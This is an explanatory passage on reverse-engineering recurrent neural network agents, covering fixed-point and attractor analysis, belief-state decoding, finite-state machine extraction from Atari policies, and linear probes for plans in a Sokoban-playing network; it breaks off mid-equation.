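The rule $h' = \lambda h + x$ has the single number $\lambda$ as its Jacobian, and for $\lambda$ below 1 its only fixed point at zero input is 0. If the input is a cue of size 1 at the start and zero from then on, after 20 steps the state has shrunk to about 0.82 for $\lambda = 0.99$ and to about one millionth for $\lambda = 0.5$. The time constants are about 99 steps and 1.4 steps, respectively. As with the corridor agents, a probe used right after the cue would give the same result for both, but 20 steps later a little noise is enough to hide the cue when $\lambda = 0.5$.

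At zero input, the rule $h' = \tanh(2h + x)$ has fixed points where $h = \tanh(2h)$, which are 0 and about $\pm 0.958$. Its slope at a fixed point $h^*$ is $2(1 - h^{*2})$. At 0 the slope is 2, so a small displacement roughly doubles at each step and the state moves away from 0. At $\pm 0.958$ the slope is about 0.17, so a small displacement shrinks to about a sixth of its size at each step. The unit can therefore store one bit, with 0 as the boundary between its two values.

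This analysis also predicts which inputs will flip the bit. Suppose the state is $+0.958$ and a pulse $x$ arrives for one step. The next state is $\tanh(1.915 + x)$, which is negative only if $x$ is below about $-1.915$. Once the state is negative, repeated updates move it to $-0.958$. The table shows the state after a given number of steps.

| Input | 1 | 2 | 4 | 6 | 8 | 10 | 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
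| −1.9, one step | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.12 | 0.44 | 0.89 | 0.96 | 0.96 |
| −2.0, one step | −0.08 | −0.17 | −0.57 | −0.93 | −0.96 | −0.96 | −0.96 |
| −0.6, one step | 0.87 | 0.94 | 0.96 | 0.96 | 0.96 | 0.96 | 0.96 |
| −0.6, held | 0.87 | 0.81 | 0.74 | 0.67 | 0.57 | 0.37 | −0.30 |

The method begins by choosing an input because a constant input changes the rule and therefore its fixed points, as the last row shows. At $x = -0.5$ the upper fixed point still exists, at about 0.80, and the state can stay there indefinitely. When $x$ is below about $-0.533$, that fixed point disappears. At $x = -0.6$ the state slows down near 0.7, where the fixed point used to be, and then keeps falling. Sussillo and Barak call such a slow point a ghost.

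### Bits, waves and averages in larger networks

Sussillo and Barak trained a network of 1,000 units on a three-bit version of this memory. Three input channels carry occasional pulses of $+1$ or $-1$, and three outputs must each show the sign of the last pulse on their own channel. Starting from 600 states the network had visited, the search found 26 fixed points. Eight were attractors, one for each combination of the three bits, and two had four unstable directions and no obvious use. The other 16 were saddles with a single unstable direction.

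To check that the network used its saddles, they varied the size of a pulse that normally flips one bit. As the pulse grew from 0 to 1, the trajectory passed closer to a saddle and then crossed to the other attractor. The network therefore had the same kind of threshold as in the one-bit case, although nobody had designed it to have one.

Another of their networks, with 200 units, produced sine waves at any of 51 frequencies, selected by a constant input. For each input, they found a fixed point in the middle of the loop the state traced. Linearising around that point gave two unstable directions in which the state spirals outwards. The speed of rotation predicted from the eigenvalues closely matched the target frequency, even though the oscillating network never came near the fixed point.

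Sussillo and Barak trained a network of 100 units to output the average of the last two pulses, which required it to store two continuous values. They found only two true fixed points, along with a two-dimensional sheet of slow points. When left alone for 1,000 seconds, the state drifted visibly across the sheet, but an ordinary trial lasted about 30 seconds. When they added random noise to the recurrent weights, the output began to drift. The sheet stayed in about the same place, but the state moved faster along it. A list of what each position on the sheet encodes would therefore have changed little, even though the memory had become worse.

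### A line attractor in networks that judge reviews

All of these were toy tasks. *Reverse engineering recurrent networks for sentiment classification reveals line attractor dynamics* (Maheswaranathan, Williams and colleagues, 2019) applied the method to networks that read a review one token at a time and decide whether it is positive or negative. The activity of single units looked inscrutable, but two or three directions accounted for about 90% of the variance in the hidden state. The state moved towards one end of this small space when the network read words like "amazing" and towards the other end when it read words like "horrible".

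Maheswaranathan and colleagues suspected a *line attractor*, which is a line of fixed points. The state stays wherever on the line an input leaves it, and displacements away from the line die out. The rule $h' = h$ from the corridor example is a one-dimensional line attractor. In each network they found about 500 approximate fixed points, spread along a curve that pointed in the same direction as the output weights. When they started a network from randomly chosen states it had visited before and gave it no input, its state almost stopped changing within a few steps.

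They then linearised each network to work out what a single word does. If $J_{\text{in}}$ is the matrix of the state's sensitivities to the input, a word $x$ read $k$ steps before the end changes the final state by about

$$J^k J_{\text{in}}\,x = \sum_a \lambda_a^k \; r_a \,(\ell_a^\top J_{\text{in}}\,x).$$

Here $\ell_a$ and $r_a$ are the left and right eigenvectors for eigenvalue $\lambda_a$. The bracket gives the strength of the word's push on pattern $a$, $r_a$ is the direction in which the network stores that push, and $\lambda_a^k$ is the fraction of it that survives. In a network trained on Yelp reviews, the slowest pattern had a time constant of around 1,000 tokens and the next two around 100. The average review is about 175 words long, so by the end, its first word keeps about 84% of its effect in the slowest pattern and 17% in each of the next two.

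Positive and negative words pushed the slowest pattern in opposite directions, and neutral words barely moved it. The network stored these pushes along the line of fixed points. In effect, it kept a running count of positive words minus negative ones.

The linear approximation greatly simplifies a network that looked unreadable, but it made an error of around 10% at each step. These errors accumulated, so the linearised network classified reviews much worse than the original. A linear model trained from scratch was only about 3% worse than the original, which shows that a linear rule can perform most of the task, but applying the trained network's linear approximations one step after another doesn't reproduce that network.

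A count also ignores word order, and Maheswaranathan and colleagues speculate that some undiscovered mechanism handles phrases such as "not bad". They infer this from the gated networks' advantage over a classifier given only which words occur. That advantage is clear only on Yelp, where the gated networks led by 1.7 to 2.5 percentage points. On IMDB film reviews, the word-only classifier beat every network, and on the third dataset no network led it by more than about half a point. Some of these networks may therefore do little more than keep a count.

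### Do different networks find the same solution?

Maheswaranathan and colleagues trained four kinds of recurrent network on three datasets and found the same line attractor in nearly every combination. The clearest exception, a plain recurrent network trained on Yelp, had an unstable oscillation. Research on thousands of networks trained on neuroscience tasks similarly found that the shapes their hidden states traced out varied greatly with the architecture, but the arrangement of fixed points, and of the transitions between them, often looked the same. If this held in general, it would be a strong reason to explain agents in terms of dynamics, because a diagram of attractors would transfer from one agent to another, whereas researchers would have to rebuild a catalogue of directions for each one.

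The pattern doesn't hold everywhere, even within text classification. *Interpretability of the Intent Detection Problem* found that the number and kinds of fixed points in networks that sort user requests by intent depended on the type of recurrent cell and on the network's parameters. *Single-unit activations confer inductive biases for emergent circuit solutions to cognitive tasks* reports that networks of $\tanh$ units represented tasks differently from networks of two other common kinds of unit. The difference existed before training, and training amplified it.

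Networks with the same architecture can also differ. *Charting and navigating the space of solutions for recurrent neural networks* (2021) compared networks trained on the same task and found that their varied behaviour came from only a handful of distinct dynamical mechanisms. An investigator who analyses one network may therefore have found only one of several mechanisms. *Multiple mechanisms of rhythm switching in recurrent neural networks* (2026) similarly reports several internal structures for the same task and training objective, and recommends checking many training runs to make sure a finding is not an accident of one run.

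Huang, Singh and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring and Controlling Solution Degeneracy across Task-Trained Recurrent Neural Networks*, measured this variety, called *degeneracy*, in 3,400 networks. The four tasks were the flip-flop memory, sine waves, comparing two pulses across a delay, and tracking a position from speed and direction. In each condition they trained 50 networks from different random starting weights to a similar final error. To compare the dynamics of two networks, they fitted to each a matrix, $A_1$ or $A_2$, that predicts the next step of its activity from recent ones, and measured how close they could bring the two matrices by rotation and reflection:

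$$d = \min_{C}\,\lVert A_1 - C A_2 C^{-1}\rVert.$$

They compared the recurrent weights directly, after matching the units as well as possible. To compare behaviour, they doubled the length of the trial or the delay and measured how much the networks' errors varied. The table shows how the differences between networks changed as each factor increased.

| Factor | Dynamics | Weights | Behaviour on longer trials |
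|---|---|---|---|
| Harder task | less varied | more varied | less varied |
| More change of internal features in training | less varied | more varied | more varied |
| Larger network | less varied | less varied | less varied |
| Penalty favouring sparse or low-rank weights | less varied | less varied | less varied |

The result for network size comes from a set-up that kept the amount of feature learning constant. In ordinary training, wider networks tend to rely more on their random starting features, which can make their dynamics more varied.

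The top row supports describing networks by their dynamics. On harder tasks, networks with increasingly different wiring moved through their states in increasingly similar ways, so a description of that movement transfers better between networks than a description of their connections. The second row shows that similar dynamics on familiar inputs do not guarantee similar behaviour on new ones. Networks whose dynamics agreed closely on the training task diverged more when the trials got longer, possibly because they had overfitted.

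Attractors may be common partly because ordinary training favours simple solutions. *Discovering alternative solutions beyond the simplicity bias in recurrent neural networks* (2025) describes networks that solve such tasks without fixed-point attractors or sheets of slow points. These networks sometimes do better on inputs unlike those in training.

Degeneracy limits what an investigator can conclude about other networks trained the same way, including the same agent after retraining, but it does not undermine the analysis of an individual network. If an agent has eight attractors, that finding holds even if the other networks have a different number.

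### From separate fixed points to a working model

After a search, the investigator has a collection of fixed points and a linear rule around each, but no procedure for combining them. In *Reverse engineering recurrent neural networks with Jacobian switching linear dynamical systems*, Smith, Linderman and Sussillo (2021) point out that it is unclear which rule applies to a state between several fixed points. They also note that errors accumulate when the investigator runs the linear rules forward, as they did in the sentiment networks.

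Their solution is to train a second system alongside the network. It has its own state $a_t$ and a small helper network $E$ that looks at this state and picks a point to linearise around:

$$e_t = E(a_{t-1}), \qquad a_t = e_t + J(e_t)\,(a_{t-1} - e_t) + J_{\text{in}}(e_t)\,(x_t - x^*).$$

Both Jacobians are of the original network, evaluated at the chosen point, and $x^*$ is a reference input, usually zero. Training rewards four things: the network solves the task, the linear system solves it too, the chosen points are close to fixed points of the network, and the two systems' states stay close together. The result is a *switching linear system*, which follows a linear rule at every step, but the rule can change as the state moves.

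Smith and colleagues tested the switching system on the three-bit memory with a network of 100 units. It ran through whole trials on its own with much less error than the standard method, even though the standard method received the network's true state at every step. The chosen points revealed eight fixed points, as expected. Each fixed point typically had two or three eigenvalues within 0.025 of 1. A real eigenvalue of 0.975 gives a time constant of about 40 steps, so these memories hold well but not perfectly.

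However, joint training changes the network by pushing it towards solutions that linear rules can describe, so the clear picture is of an agent trained to be interpretable. To apply the method to an existing agent, the investigator would have to retrain it and then show that the new version behaves like the old one. Joint training may be worthwhile for someone who is still choosing how to build an agent.

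Smith and colleagues also mention a theoretical weakness of linearisation. A theorem guarantees that the linear approximation is qualitatively right near a fixed point only if no eigenvalue has a magnitude of exactly 1. A perfect line attractor has such an eigenvalue, because displacements along the line neither grow nor shrink. Smith and colleagues report that this hasn't caused major problems in practice.

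For agents that switch between a few discrete memories, *Interpreting recurrent neural networks behaviour via excitable network attractors* (Ceni, Ashwin and Livi, 2019) reduces the dynamics to a graph whose nodes are stable fixed points. An arrow runs from one node to another if a small enough push carries the state between them, and the arrow's *excitability threshold* is the size of the smallest push that does so. The graph of the $\tanh$ unit has two nodes and an arrow each way, with a threshold of about 1.915 for a one-step pulse.

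Ceni and colleagues' main example is a two-bit memory. Its ideal graph has four nodes and eight arrows, since each input pulse either leaves a bit unchanged or flips it. They extract the graph from a recorded trajectory of the trained network and use it to explain the network's errors and estimate how much noise the memory can withstand. An investigator can test the graph, because a missing arrow, or one with too high a threshold, predicts a particular failure after a particular input.

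They also found that the state usually occupies only a few dimensions but briefly uses additional ones when it switches. Investigators often begin by keeping only the few directions in which the state varies most, which can remove the switching mechanism while preserving nearly all of the variance. Sussillo and Barak avoided this by including the direction of the input pulse when they plotted the effect of different pulse sizes.

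### Moving inputs, passing states and large memories

The search for fixed points assumes a constant input, but an agent's observations usually change. Sussillo and Barak left the analysis of varying inputs as a possible extension. Investigators usually repeat the search for many inputs. *Single-unit activations confer inductive biases for emergent circuit solutions to cognitive tasks* computed the fixed points for 50 combinations of inputs in a task with a context cue and sensory evidence. *Flexible multitask computation in recurrent networks utilizes shared dynamical motifs* found that, in networks trained on many tasks, fixed points persisted across different inputs and several tasks often shared them.

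Searching for fixed points with the input held constant works best when the inputs are few or change slowly enough for the state to keep up with the moving fixed points. Fifty input combinations may cover a laboratory task, but not what a camera sees in a house. If an agent's actions and observations settle into a repeating cycle, holding the observation constant removes the feedback loop that produces it.

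Memory can also exist without any attractor to hold it. Consider a row of 20 units in which the first copies the input and every other unit copies the unit before it:

$$h_1' = x, \qquad h_i' = h_{i-1} \quad (i = 2,\dots,20).$$

A cue travels down the row at full strength and leaves the end after 20 steps, so the network retains it perfectly for long enough to cross a ten-tile corridor. The cue's position also shows how long ago it arrived, which the state of a network that has settled at a fixed point cannot show. The only fixed point at zero input is the empty row, and every eigenvalue of the Jacobian is zero, so an investigator who used only the eigenvalues would wrongly conclude that the network loses the cue at once.

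The eigenvalues are misleading here because they describe what eventually happens to a displacement, and the task may be over by then. The Jacobian still contains the answer, because $J^k$ stays nonzero until the twentieth step. A careful investigator therefore also computes $J^k$ for the number of steps that matter. If the update rule is nonlinear, the investigator can compute the Jacobians along an actual trajectory. Both are still dynamical analyses, but neither produces a short list of fixed points.

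Fixed points are hard to list when the hidden state is large. The function $q$ can have many local minima, and a search from visited states is not guaranteed to find every fixed point. Sussillo and Barak deliberately chose simple tasks and left open whether the method would work on higher-dimensional ones. The number of fixed points can also grow exponentially. A memory for $N$ independent bits needs $2^N$ attractors, so three bits need eight, and an agent that records which of twenty doors are locked could have more than a million.

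Nobody would need to inspect them all if the bits really are independent. The investigator could find the directions that belong to one door, show that the door's bit behaves like the $\tanh$ unit, and repeat this for the other nineteen. But she would need a catalogue of features to know which directions belong to which door. The sentiment networks were easier because their task needs little more than a single running total.

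### The same geometry with opposite meanings

Even a complete map of fixed points, slopes and thresholds leaves out what the states stand for. Suppose that two corridor agents both use a $\tanh$ unit. In agent A, grass produces a pulse of $+2$ and sand a pulse of $-2$, and the agent turns left if $h$ is positive. In agent B the pulses have the opposite signs, and the agent turns left if $h$ is negative. Writing $g = -h$ for the relabelled state turns one rule into the other:

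$$g' = -\tanh(2h + x) = \tanh(2g - x).$$

With no input, both agents follow the same rule, so they have the same three fixed points, the same slopes of 2 and 0.17, and the same resistance to disturbance. Both also turn correctly in every maze. But if an investigator copies agent A's state after the grass cue into agent B, agent B turns right. The investigator could not have predicted this from either agent's map between cues.

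If a dynamical account covers the input and output weights as well as that map, it shows that a positive pulse leads to a left turn in agent A and a right turn in agent B. That distinguishes the two agents, but it doesn't connect the pulse with grass. If the designers had used those tile codes for a locked and an unlocked door instead, every equation inside the agent would be the same. To make the connection, somebody has to record what was in the world when the pulse arrived, as an investigator does when she labels data for a probe. Maheswaranathan and colleagues did this for the two ends of their line with words that a separate classifier had already scored as positive or negative.

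## The hidden state as a running belief or a small machine

For some tasks, an investigator can work out in advance what an agent should remember and how it should update that memory, then compare the agent's hidden state with the result. If the agent has to judge something it can't see, probability theory gives the correct *belief state* and the rule for updating it. A belief state is the probability of each possible hidden situation, given everything observed so far. If the agent only has to tell a few cases apart, the investigator can write down a *finite-state machine*, a list of states with a table of the moves between them.

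### Evidence as a running sum

Suppose that a reward is equally likely to be on the left or the right of a maze, and that the agent receives independent hints, each of which points to the correct side 80% of the time. After a hint $o$, Bayes' rule gives

$$P(\text{left}\mid o)=\frac{P(o\mid\text{left})\,P(\text{left})}{P(o\mid\text{left})\,P(\text{left})+P(o\mid\text{right})\,P(\text{right})}.$$

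The odds, meaning the probability of left divided by the probability of right, are easier to follow. A "left" hint multiplies them by $0.8/0.2=4$, and a "right" hint divides them by 4. After left, left, right, the odds are $1\times4\times4\div4$, or 4 to 1, so the probability of left is 0.8. The order of the hints doesn't matter, so the agent needs only one number, the count of left hints minus right hints. A line attractor like the one in the sentiment networks can store it.

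The order does matter if the hidden situation can change. Writing $w$ for the situation and $b(w)$ for its probability, the general update after action $a$ and observation $o'$ is

$$b'(w') \;\propto\; P(o'\mid w')\sum_{w}P(w'\mid w,a)\,b(w),$$

where $\propto$ means that we rescale the results to add up to 1. The sum allows for changes in the world since the last observation, and the factor in front weighs the new evidence.

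If the reward switches sides with probability 0.1 between hints, left, left, right gives odds of only about 1.3 to 1 for left, whereas right, left, left gives about 5.2 to 1, because recent hints count for more. The odds never exceed about 27 to 1, however many left hints arrive in a row, and they drift back to even without hints. Some fading is therefore part of the correct update in a maze that changes, although it was a flaw in one of the corridor agents, whose cue never went out of date.

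### How much of the belief a trained agent holds

An agent that knows the correct belief needs nothing else from its history to act optimally. In *Recurrent networks, hidden states and beliefs in partially observable environments*, Lambrechts, Bolland and Ernst (2022) asked whether ordinary training leads recurrent agents to compute this belief. They trained agents to estimate the future reward of each action, but not to represent probabilities. The tasks were T-mazes and a mountain walk in which the agent observes only a noisy reading of its altitude. They knew the rules of each environment, so they could compute the belief exactly in the mazes and approximate it on the mountain with a set of simulated positions.

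They then estimated the mutual information between the hidden state and the belief, the number of bits each gives about the other. In a maze with a 50-step corridor and no randomness, the agent could be at any of 51 positions in either of two layouts, so the belief contains at most $\log_2 102 \approx 6.67$ bits. The best agents reached about 6.5. No network with less than 5 bits earned the maximum reward. Mutual information and reward rose together during training, with a correlation of 0.82 in this maze and 0.53 to 0.60 in the other four tasks.

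These totals are weak evidence about whether the state holds the one bit that determines the turn. Position accounts for 5.67 of the 6.67 bits, so a state that tracked position perfectly but had lost the cue would still exceed 5 bits. Position is useful to these agents because they have to estimate the value of the reward, which is lower when the reward is further away. But an investigator who wants to know whether the agent remembers the cue should measure information about the cue separately.

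In another experiment, Lambrechts and colleagues separated the relevant and irrelevant parts of the belief. They gave the agent noisy observations of added variables that drifted at random and had no effect on the reward. During training, the hidden state generally gained information about the relevant variables and lost information about the irrelevant ones. In the maze, this continued long after the agent had reached the best possible reward. So the state approximates the part of the belief that matters for reward, and an investigator who looks for the full belief may be looking for information the agent didn't need to keep.

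### Comparing an agent with the ideal one

*Meta-trained agents implement Bayes-optimal agents* (Mikulik, Delétang and colleagues, 2020) compares recurrent networks with agents that make the best possible use of the evidence. The networks are trained by *meta-training*, in which every episode presents a new task from the same family, so the network has to learn about that task within the episode. In one family, the task is to predict tosses of a coin of unknown bias. If every bias is equally likely at first, the ideal predictor starts two counters, $\alpha$ and $\beta$, at 1. It adds 1 to $\alpha$ for each head and 1 to $\beta$ for each tail, and predicts heads with probability $\alpha/(\alpha+\beta)$. After heads, tails, heads, this probability is $3/5$.

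The tasks were ten prediction tasks and four two-armed bandits, in which the agent repeatedly chooses between two levers with unknown payoffs. Each episode lasted 20 steps. After training, the networks' predictions and rewards were almost indistinguishable from those of the ideal agents.

A network could match the ideal agent's behaviour but compute its answers differently, so Mikulik and colleagues also compared the two agents' states. In computer science, machine $M$ *simulates* machine $N$ if some map $\phi$ translates every state of $N$ into a state of $M$ that has the same outputs, and the translated states follow one another correctly under every input. To test an approximate version of this, the researchers reduced the network's state to its two to four main directions of variation, one for each number the ideal agent needs. These directions kept 88% to 97% of the variance. They then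 trained small neural networks to translate between the two agents' states, and measured the errors in the translated states and in the outputs those states produced.

Translation from the network to the ideal agent worked well on both measures, but in the opposite direction the outputs were sometimes clearly wrong. Mikulik and colleagues suspect that the networks store more information than they need. For example, the sequences heads-tails-heads and tails-heads-heads leave the ideal predictor with the same counts but may leave the network in two different states, and a map from the ideal predictor's single state cannot produce both.

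They also found that in the bandit tasks, even the states of untrained networks closely matched the ideal agent's after translation. A large recurrent network with random weights probably gives almost every history its own state, so the translator, rather than the network, can compute the belief. A match between states is therefore weak evidence unless the outputs also match.

The same problem affects the measurements in bits. The belief is a function of the history, so a state that recorded every observation would contain all the information about the belief, even if the network had inferred nothing. The fading of irrelevant variables is evidence that trained agents are more selective than a full record.

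An agent with the correct belief may still not act Bayes-optimally. A Bayes-optimal agent maximizes only the average reward, and treats an unfamiliar situation as if its uncertainties were known. *Beyond Bayes-optimality* (2022) describes changes to meta-training that produced agents sensitive to risk and to their own lack of knowledge.

### The shape of beliefs in a trained network

If there are three possible situations, every belief about which one holds is a point in a triangle whose corners stand for certainty. In *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024) used this geometry to predict what they would find inside a network. They trained small transformers to predict the next symbol in sequences from a random process with hidden states. For a three-state process called Mess3, Bayes' rule places the beliefs in a fractal pattern.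 A linear map from the network's 64 activations to the triangle reproduced the pattern, and still did so when the researchers fitted it on 20% of the inputs and tested it on the rest. When they shuffled which belief belonged to which input, the map sent everything to the centre of the triangle.

A second process produces two random bits and then a third that is 1 if the first two differ. The second bit is equally likely to be 0 or 1 whatever the first bit was, so a network could discard the first bit without harming its prediction of the second, but it would then fail on the third. This process has 36 distinct belief states, many of which share the same next-symbol prediction. Shai and colleagues found that distances between the network's representations matched distances between beliefs ($R^2=0.95$) much more closely than distances between next-symbol predictions ($R^2=0.31$). The network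 kept distinctions that would only matter later, as the corridor agent must.

The pattern of these 36 beliefs appeared only when the researchers joined the activations of all layers. Shai and colleagues cite a 2024 hackathon project by Keenan Pepper that found the same geometry in the hidden states of recurrent networks trained on these processes. They also cite a hand-built transformer that predicts the two-bit process perfectly without a linear representation of the belief, so a failed linear probe does not prove that the belief is missing.

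The processes had only three to five hidden states. For natural language or a board game, the belief would have more dimensions than the network has activations, so the network would have to compress it. Researchers also often couldn't compute the correct belief to compare against. Shai and colleagues say that they showed where the beliefs lie but didn't test whether the network performs Bayesian updates.

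### Checking the update

Let $\beta(h)$ be the belief that an investigator decodes from hidden state $h$, and let $U$ be the correct update. The network updates its belief correctly if

$$\beta\big(f(h,o)\big)\approx U\big(\beta(h),o\big)$$

for every state and observation that matters. Accurate decoding at one moment doesn't establish this. Consider two made-up networks for the maze whose reward stays put, with $x=+1$ for a left hint and $-1$ for a right hint:

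$$s' = s + x \qquad\text{and}\qquad s' = 0.9\,s + x.$$

After any three hints, both states have the correct sign, so a probe for the more likely side scores 100% on either network. After four left hints followed by three right hints, the first state is $+1$, which is correct, while the second is about $-0.2$, which has the wrong sign. Comparing the states before and after a single step without a hint would have revealed the difference, because only the second state shrinks, by a tenth.

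Describing the second network's state as a belief is still useful, even though the belief is wrong. When the belief is near even odds, the network's update is correct for a maze in which the reward switches sides with probability 0.05. The investigator can identify the mistaken assumption and predict that the network will do worst when the informative hints came early.

A stricter test is to edit the state so that the decoded odds rise from 4:1 to 16:1, supply one right hint, and check that the decoded odds fall to 4:1 and that the agent's choices reflect the new odds. If the network stores the hints elsewhere in its state and computes the odds from them, the edit will vanish or have no effect on later choices. Mikulik and colleagues did part of this test when they placed translated states into the networks and examined the outputs. Following those states through several more observations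 would also have tested the update.

### Writing the agent down as a table

The 36 beliefs of the two-bit process form a finite-state machine, since each symbol moves the predictor from one belief to another. Mess3 has infinitely many beliefs, so a finite machine can only approximate them. The count of left hints minus right hints is a single number, but a machine needs 41 states to track it over an episode of 20 hints.

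A machine is shorter when the agent has only a few things to remember. The corridor agent needs five states. In a *Moore machine*, each state has one action, and the next observation determines the next state:

| State | Action | Grass | Sand | Floor | Junction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | wait | G | S | | |
| G | forward | | | G | L |
| S | forward | | | S | R |
| L | turn left | | | | |
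| R | turn right | | | | |

Anyone can check this agent by running a finger along the rows. The blanks are combinations that never occur.

Koul, Fern and Greydanus (2018), in *Learning Finite State Representations of Recurrent Policy Networks*, extract such tables from trained agents:

1. Run the agent and record its hidden states and the features it computes from its observations.
2. Train two autoencoders, one for each kind of vector, whose middle layers consist of units that can only be $-1$, 0 or $+1$.
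3. Insert them into the network, so that everything passing from step to step goes through these discrete codes. If performance drops, train the combined network to match the original's action probabilities.
4. Run it again, and enter in a table which code followed which, after which observation, and with what action.
5. Merge states that have the same action and whose table entries don't conflict, then merge observations that always have the same effect.

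The method works well on problems where the smallest correct machine is already known. Koul and colleagues trained networks to recognise seven standard artificial languages. With 16 discrete units for the hidden state, they recovered the smallest machine for six of them, with two to five states each. For one language, eight units gave a machine with 115 states that was right 96% of the time, while 16 units gave a perfect machine with four states. With too few units, the code loses distinctions the agent needs, and the resulting errors can make the machine larger.

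They then applied the method to six Atari games, using four code sizes for each.

| Game | Network's score | Machine's score | States before merging | States after merging | Observations after merging |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pong | 21 | 21 | 373–383 | 3–4 | 10–12 |
| Freeway | 21 | 21 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Bowling | 60 | 60 | 26–49 | 24–33 | 1 |
| Boxing | 100 | 97–100 | 1,173–2,621 | 13–14 | 79–119 |
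| Breakout | 773 | 377–423 | 1,583–1,898 | 8–11 | 27–30 |
| Space Invaders | 1,820 | 1,040–1,430 | 1,495–1,931 | 6–12 | 27–35 |

Merging never changed the score, so the losses in the last two games come from the discrete codes. Koul and colleagues traced these losses to rare moments that the autoencoders reproduced badly. In Breakout, the player must press a button after clearing the first board, and the machine never pressed it.

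The tables also seemed to show how each agent used its memory. In Pong, each observation always led to the same state, whatever the previous state was, which suggested that the agent reacts to the screen and remembers nothing. In Bowling and Freeway, there was only one observation symbol, so the machine followed a fixed sequence of actions whatever was on the screen.

### What merging hides

Danesh, Koul and colleagues (2020), in *Re-understanding Finite-State Representations of Recurrent Policy Networks*, found these small machines hard to interpret, because a single state could cover game situations that a person would consider unrelated. They returned to the larger machines that existed before the merging step and looked for *decision points*, the states from which different observations lead to different next states. From any other state, the machine moves to the same next state whatever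 it observes. One Bowling machine had 630 states and only five decision points.

The figures for Boxing show how misleading merging can be. One original machine had 1,274 states and no decision points, so it was a single fixed sequence, but the merged version had 19 states, all of them decision points. Suppose an agent always performs the actions A, B, A, C. If we merge the two states for A, the next action after A depends on the observation, although it didn't in the original machine.

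The merging algorithm allows this because blanks in the table don't conflict with anything. When nearly every screen occurs only once, almost any two states with the same action can merge, and merging tends to leave one state per action. Koul and colleagues' Pong machines had about as many observations as states before merging, and usually ended with three states for three actions. The conclusion that their Pong agent remembers nothing may therefore be a product of the algorithm.

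Danesh and colleagues next tested whether the decision points mattered. They removed branches one at a time, sent the machine down the most common branch instead, and kept each change that didn't lower the score beyond a set threshold. In all seven Atari games they studied, they could remove every decision point without lowering the score. In Pong, the one real choice, made once per round, depended on a tiny difference in the ball's position between odd and even rounds. The machine could follow the same branch every time and still win 21 to 0. A map of the pixels that influenced the choice had highlighted the ball and the paddles, so most people would have assumed that the agent was tracking the ball.

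These games contained no randomness, so the same actions always produced the same screens. An agent could therefore score highly either by responding to the ball or by replaying a successful sequence. The pruning shows that the game can be played without the observations, but the original agent did branch on them. Moving the ball mid-game and comparing the network's response with the machine's would be a better test of both.

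In two simple control tasks with random starting positions, the machines used their observations sensibly. The pruned machine for balancing a pole on a cart had four states and two decision points, and it achieved a perfect score of 500. It mostly alternated between pushing left and right, and switched from left to right when the pole's velocity passed a threshold. To read this from the table, Danesh and colleagues needed to know which features of the observations separated the branches, so this machine depends on a small list of features.

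The approach was much less successful for landing a simulated spacecraft. Pruning reduced one machine from 1,426 states to 1,387 and from 195 decision points to 184, while its score fell from 180 to 172. Merging reduced it to 41 states but lowered the score to 165. In Atari games with added randomness, different episodes passed through largely separate sets of states. A table built from recordings has no entries for combinations missing from them, so such a machine can't predict much about a new episode.

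Danesh and colleagues offer two explanations. The discrete codes may split states that the agent treats alike, in which case better codes would give a smaller machine. Or the agent may have learned many separate action sequences and may follow whichever best fits the current observation. In that case, a large table would describe the agent accurately, and a better extraction method would not shorten it.

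## A network that plans in its hidden state: the Sokoban case

For one recurrent agent, researchers have worked out what much of the hidden state encodes and how the update rule changes it. The agent plays Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes around a grid until every box is on a goal square. The player can't pull, so a box in a corner stays there, and one bad push can make a level unsolvable. The standard levels have four boxes and four goals on a 10-by-10 board with a wall around the edge.

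Unlike the agent in the T-maze, the Sokoban agent sees the whole board at every step, so it doesn't need to remember anything about the world. Its hidden state carries forward a partly finished plan. If the agent lost the plan, it could in principle compute it again from the board, but that would take time.

### A hidden state shaped like the board

*An Investigation of Model-Free Planning* (Guez, Mirza and colleagues, 2019) introduced the network, a Deep Repeated ConvLSTM, or DRC. A ConvLSTM is an LSTM whose state keeps the layout of an image. Each layer has 32 *channels*, each a map with one number for every square of the board. A layer computes the new number at a square by combining the old numbers at that square and its eight neighbours, using a small grid of weights called a *kernel*. It applies the same kernel at every square, so what it learns about pushing a box to the right in one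 part of the board also applies elsewhere.

The version called DRC(3,3) has three layers and runs through all of them three times before each move. If $u$ stands for one pass through the three layers, which Guez and colleagues call a tick, the update rule is

$$h_{t+1} = u\big(u\big(u(h_t, o_t),\, o_t\big),\, o_t\big).$$

Each layer stores two sets of maps, its output and the internal "cell" of the LSTM. On a 10 by 10 board, the hidden state therefore contains $3 \times 2 \times 32 \times 100 = 19{,}200$ numbers. After the third tick, a small conventional network turns the last layer's output into probabilities for the four moves and an estimate of future reward.

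The training is model-free, meaning the designers gave the agent neither the rules of Sokoban nor a search procedure. The agent receives 10 points for solving a level and one point for each box it pushes onto a goal. It loses one point for each box it pushes off a goal and a small amount at every step.

### Behaviour that suggests planning

Guez and colleagues proposed judging whether an agent plans by its behaviour, rather than requiring it to simulate possible futures with an explicit model, as many definitions do. An agent that plans should cope with layouts it has never seen, learn from relatively few examples, and do better when it has more time to compute.

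After a billion steps of training, DRC(3,3) solved 99% of new levels. A large image-processing network without recurrence (a ResNet) solved 96%, an LSTM whose state had no spatial layout solved 74%, and a network whose architecture copies a planning algorithm solved 56%. When tested with seven boxes after training with four, DRC(3,3)'s performance dropped by 3.5%, compared with 18.5% for DRC(1,1), which has one layer and one tick.

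Guez and colleagues tested the effect of thinking time by forcing trained agents to stand still for up to ten steps at the start of a level. The DRC networks then solved about 5% more of the medium-difficulty levels. The LSTM without a spatial layout didn't improve.

We would expect these results from an agent that plans, but they don't show what happens inside it. A large set of learned rules of thumb that take several passes to settle might also generalise well and benefit from a delay.

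### Probing for a plan

In *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024) trained their own DRC(3,3), with 1.29 million parameters, for two billion steps. It solved 76.6% of the medium levels, which a weaker network had failed to solve in ten attempts.

A linear probe learned to predict, for each square, the direction in which a box would next leave it, or that no box would. Its predictions for the whole board form chains of arrows from boxes to goals. The probe's F1 score, which is high only if it finds most of the true cases and raises few false alarms, was 86.4%. It still predicted at least 90% of the box moves fifty steps in advance. A similar probe for the agent's own movements scored 72.3%.

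To find out whether the agent used this information, they made the smallest change to the state that raised the probe's score for a chosen direction to a level $\alpha$:

$$h' = h + \frac{\max(0,\ \alpha - p^\top h)}{\lVert p\rVert^2}\; p,$$

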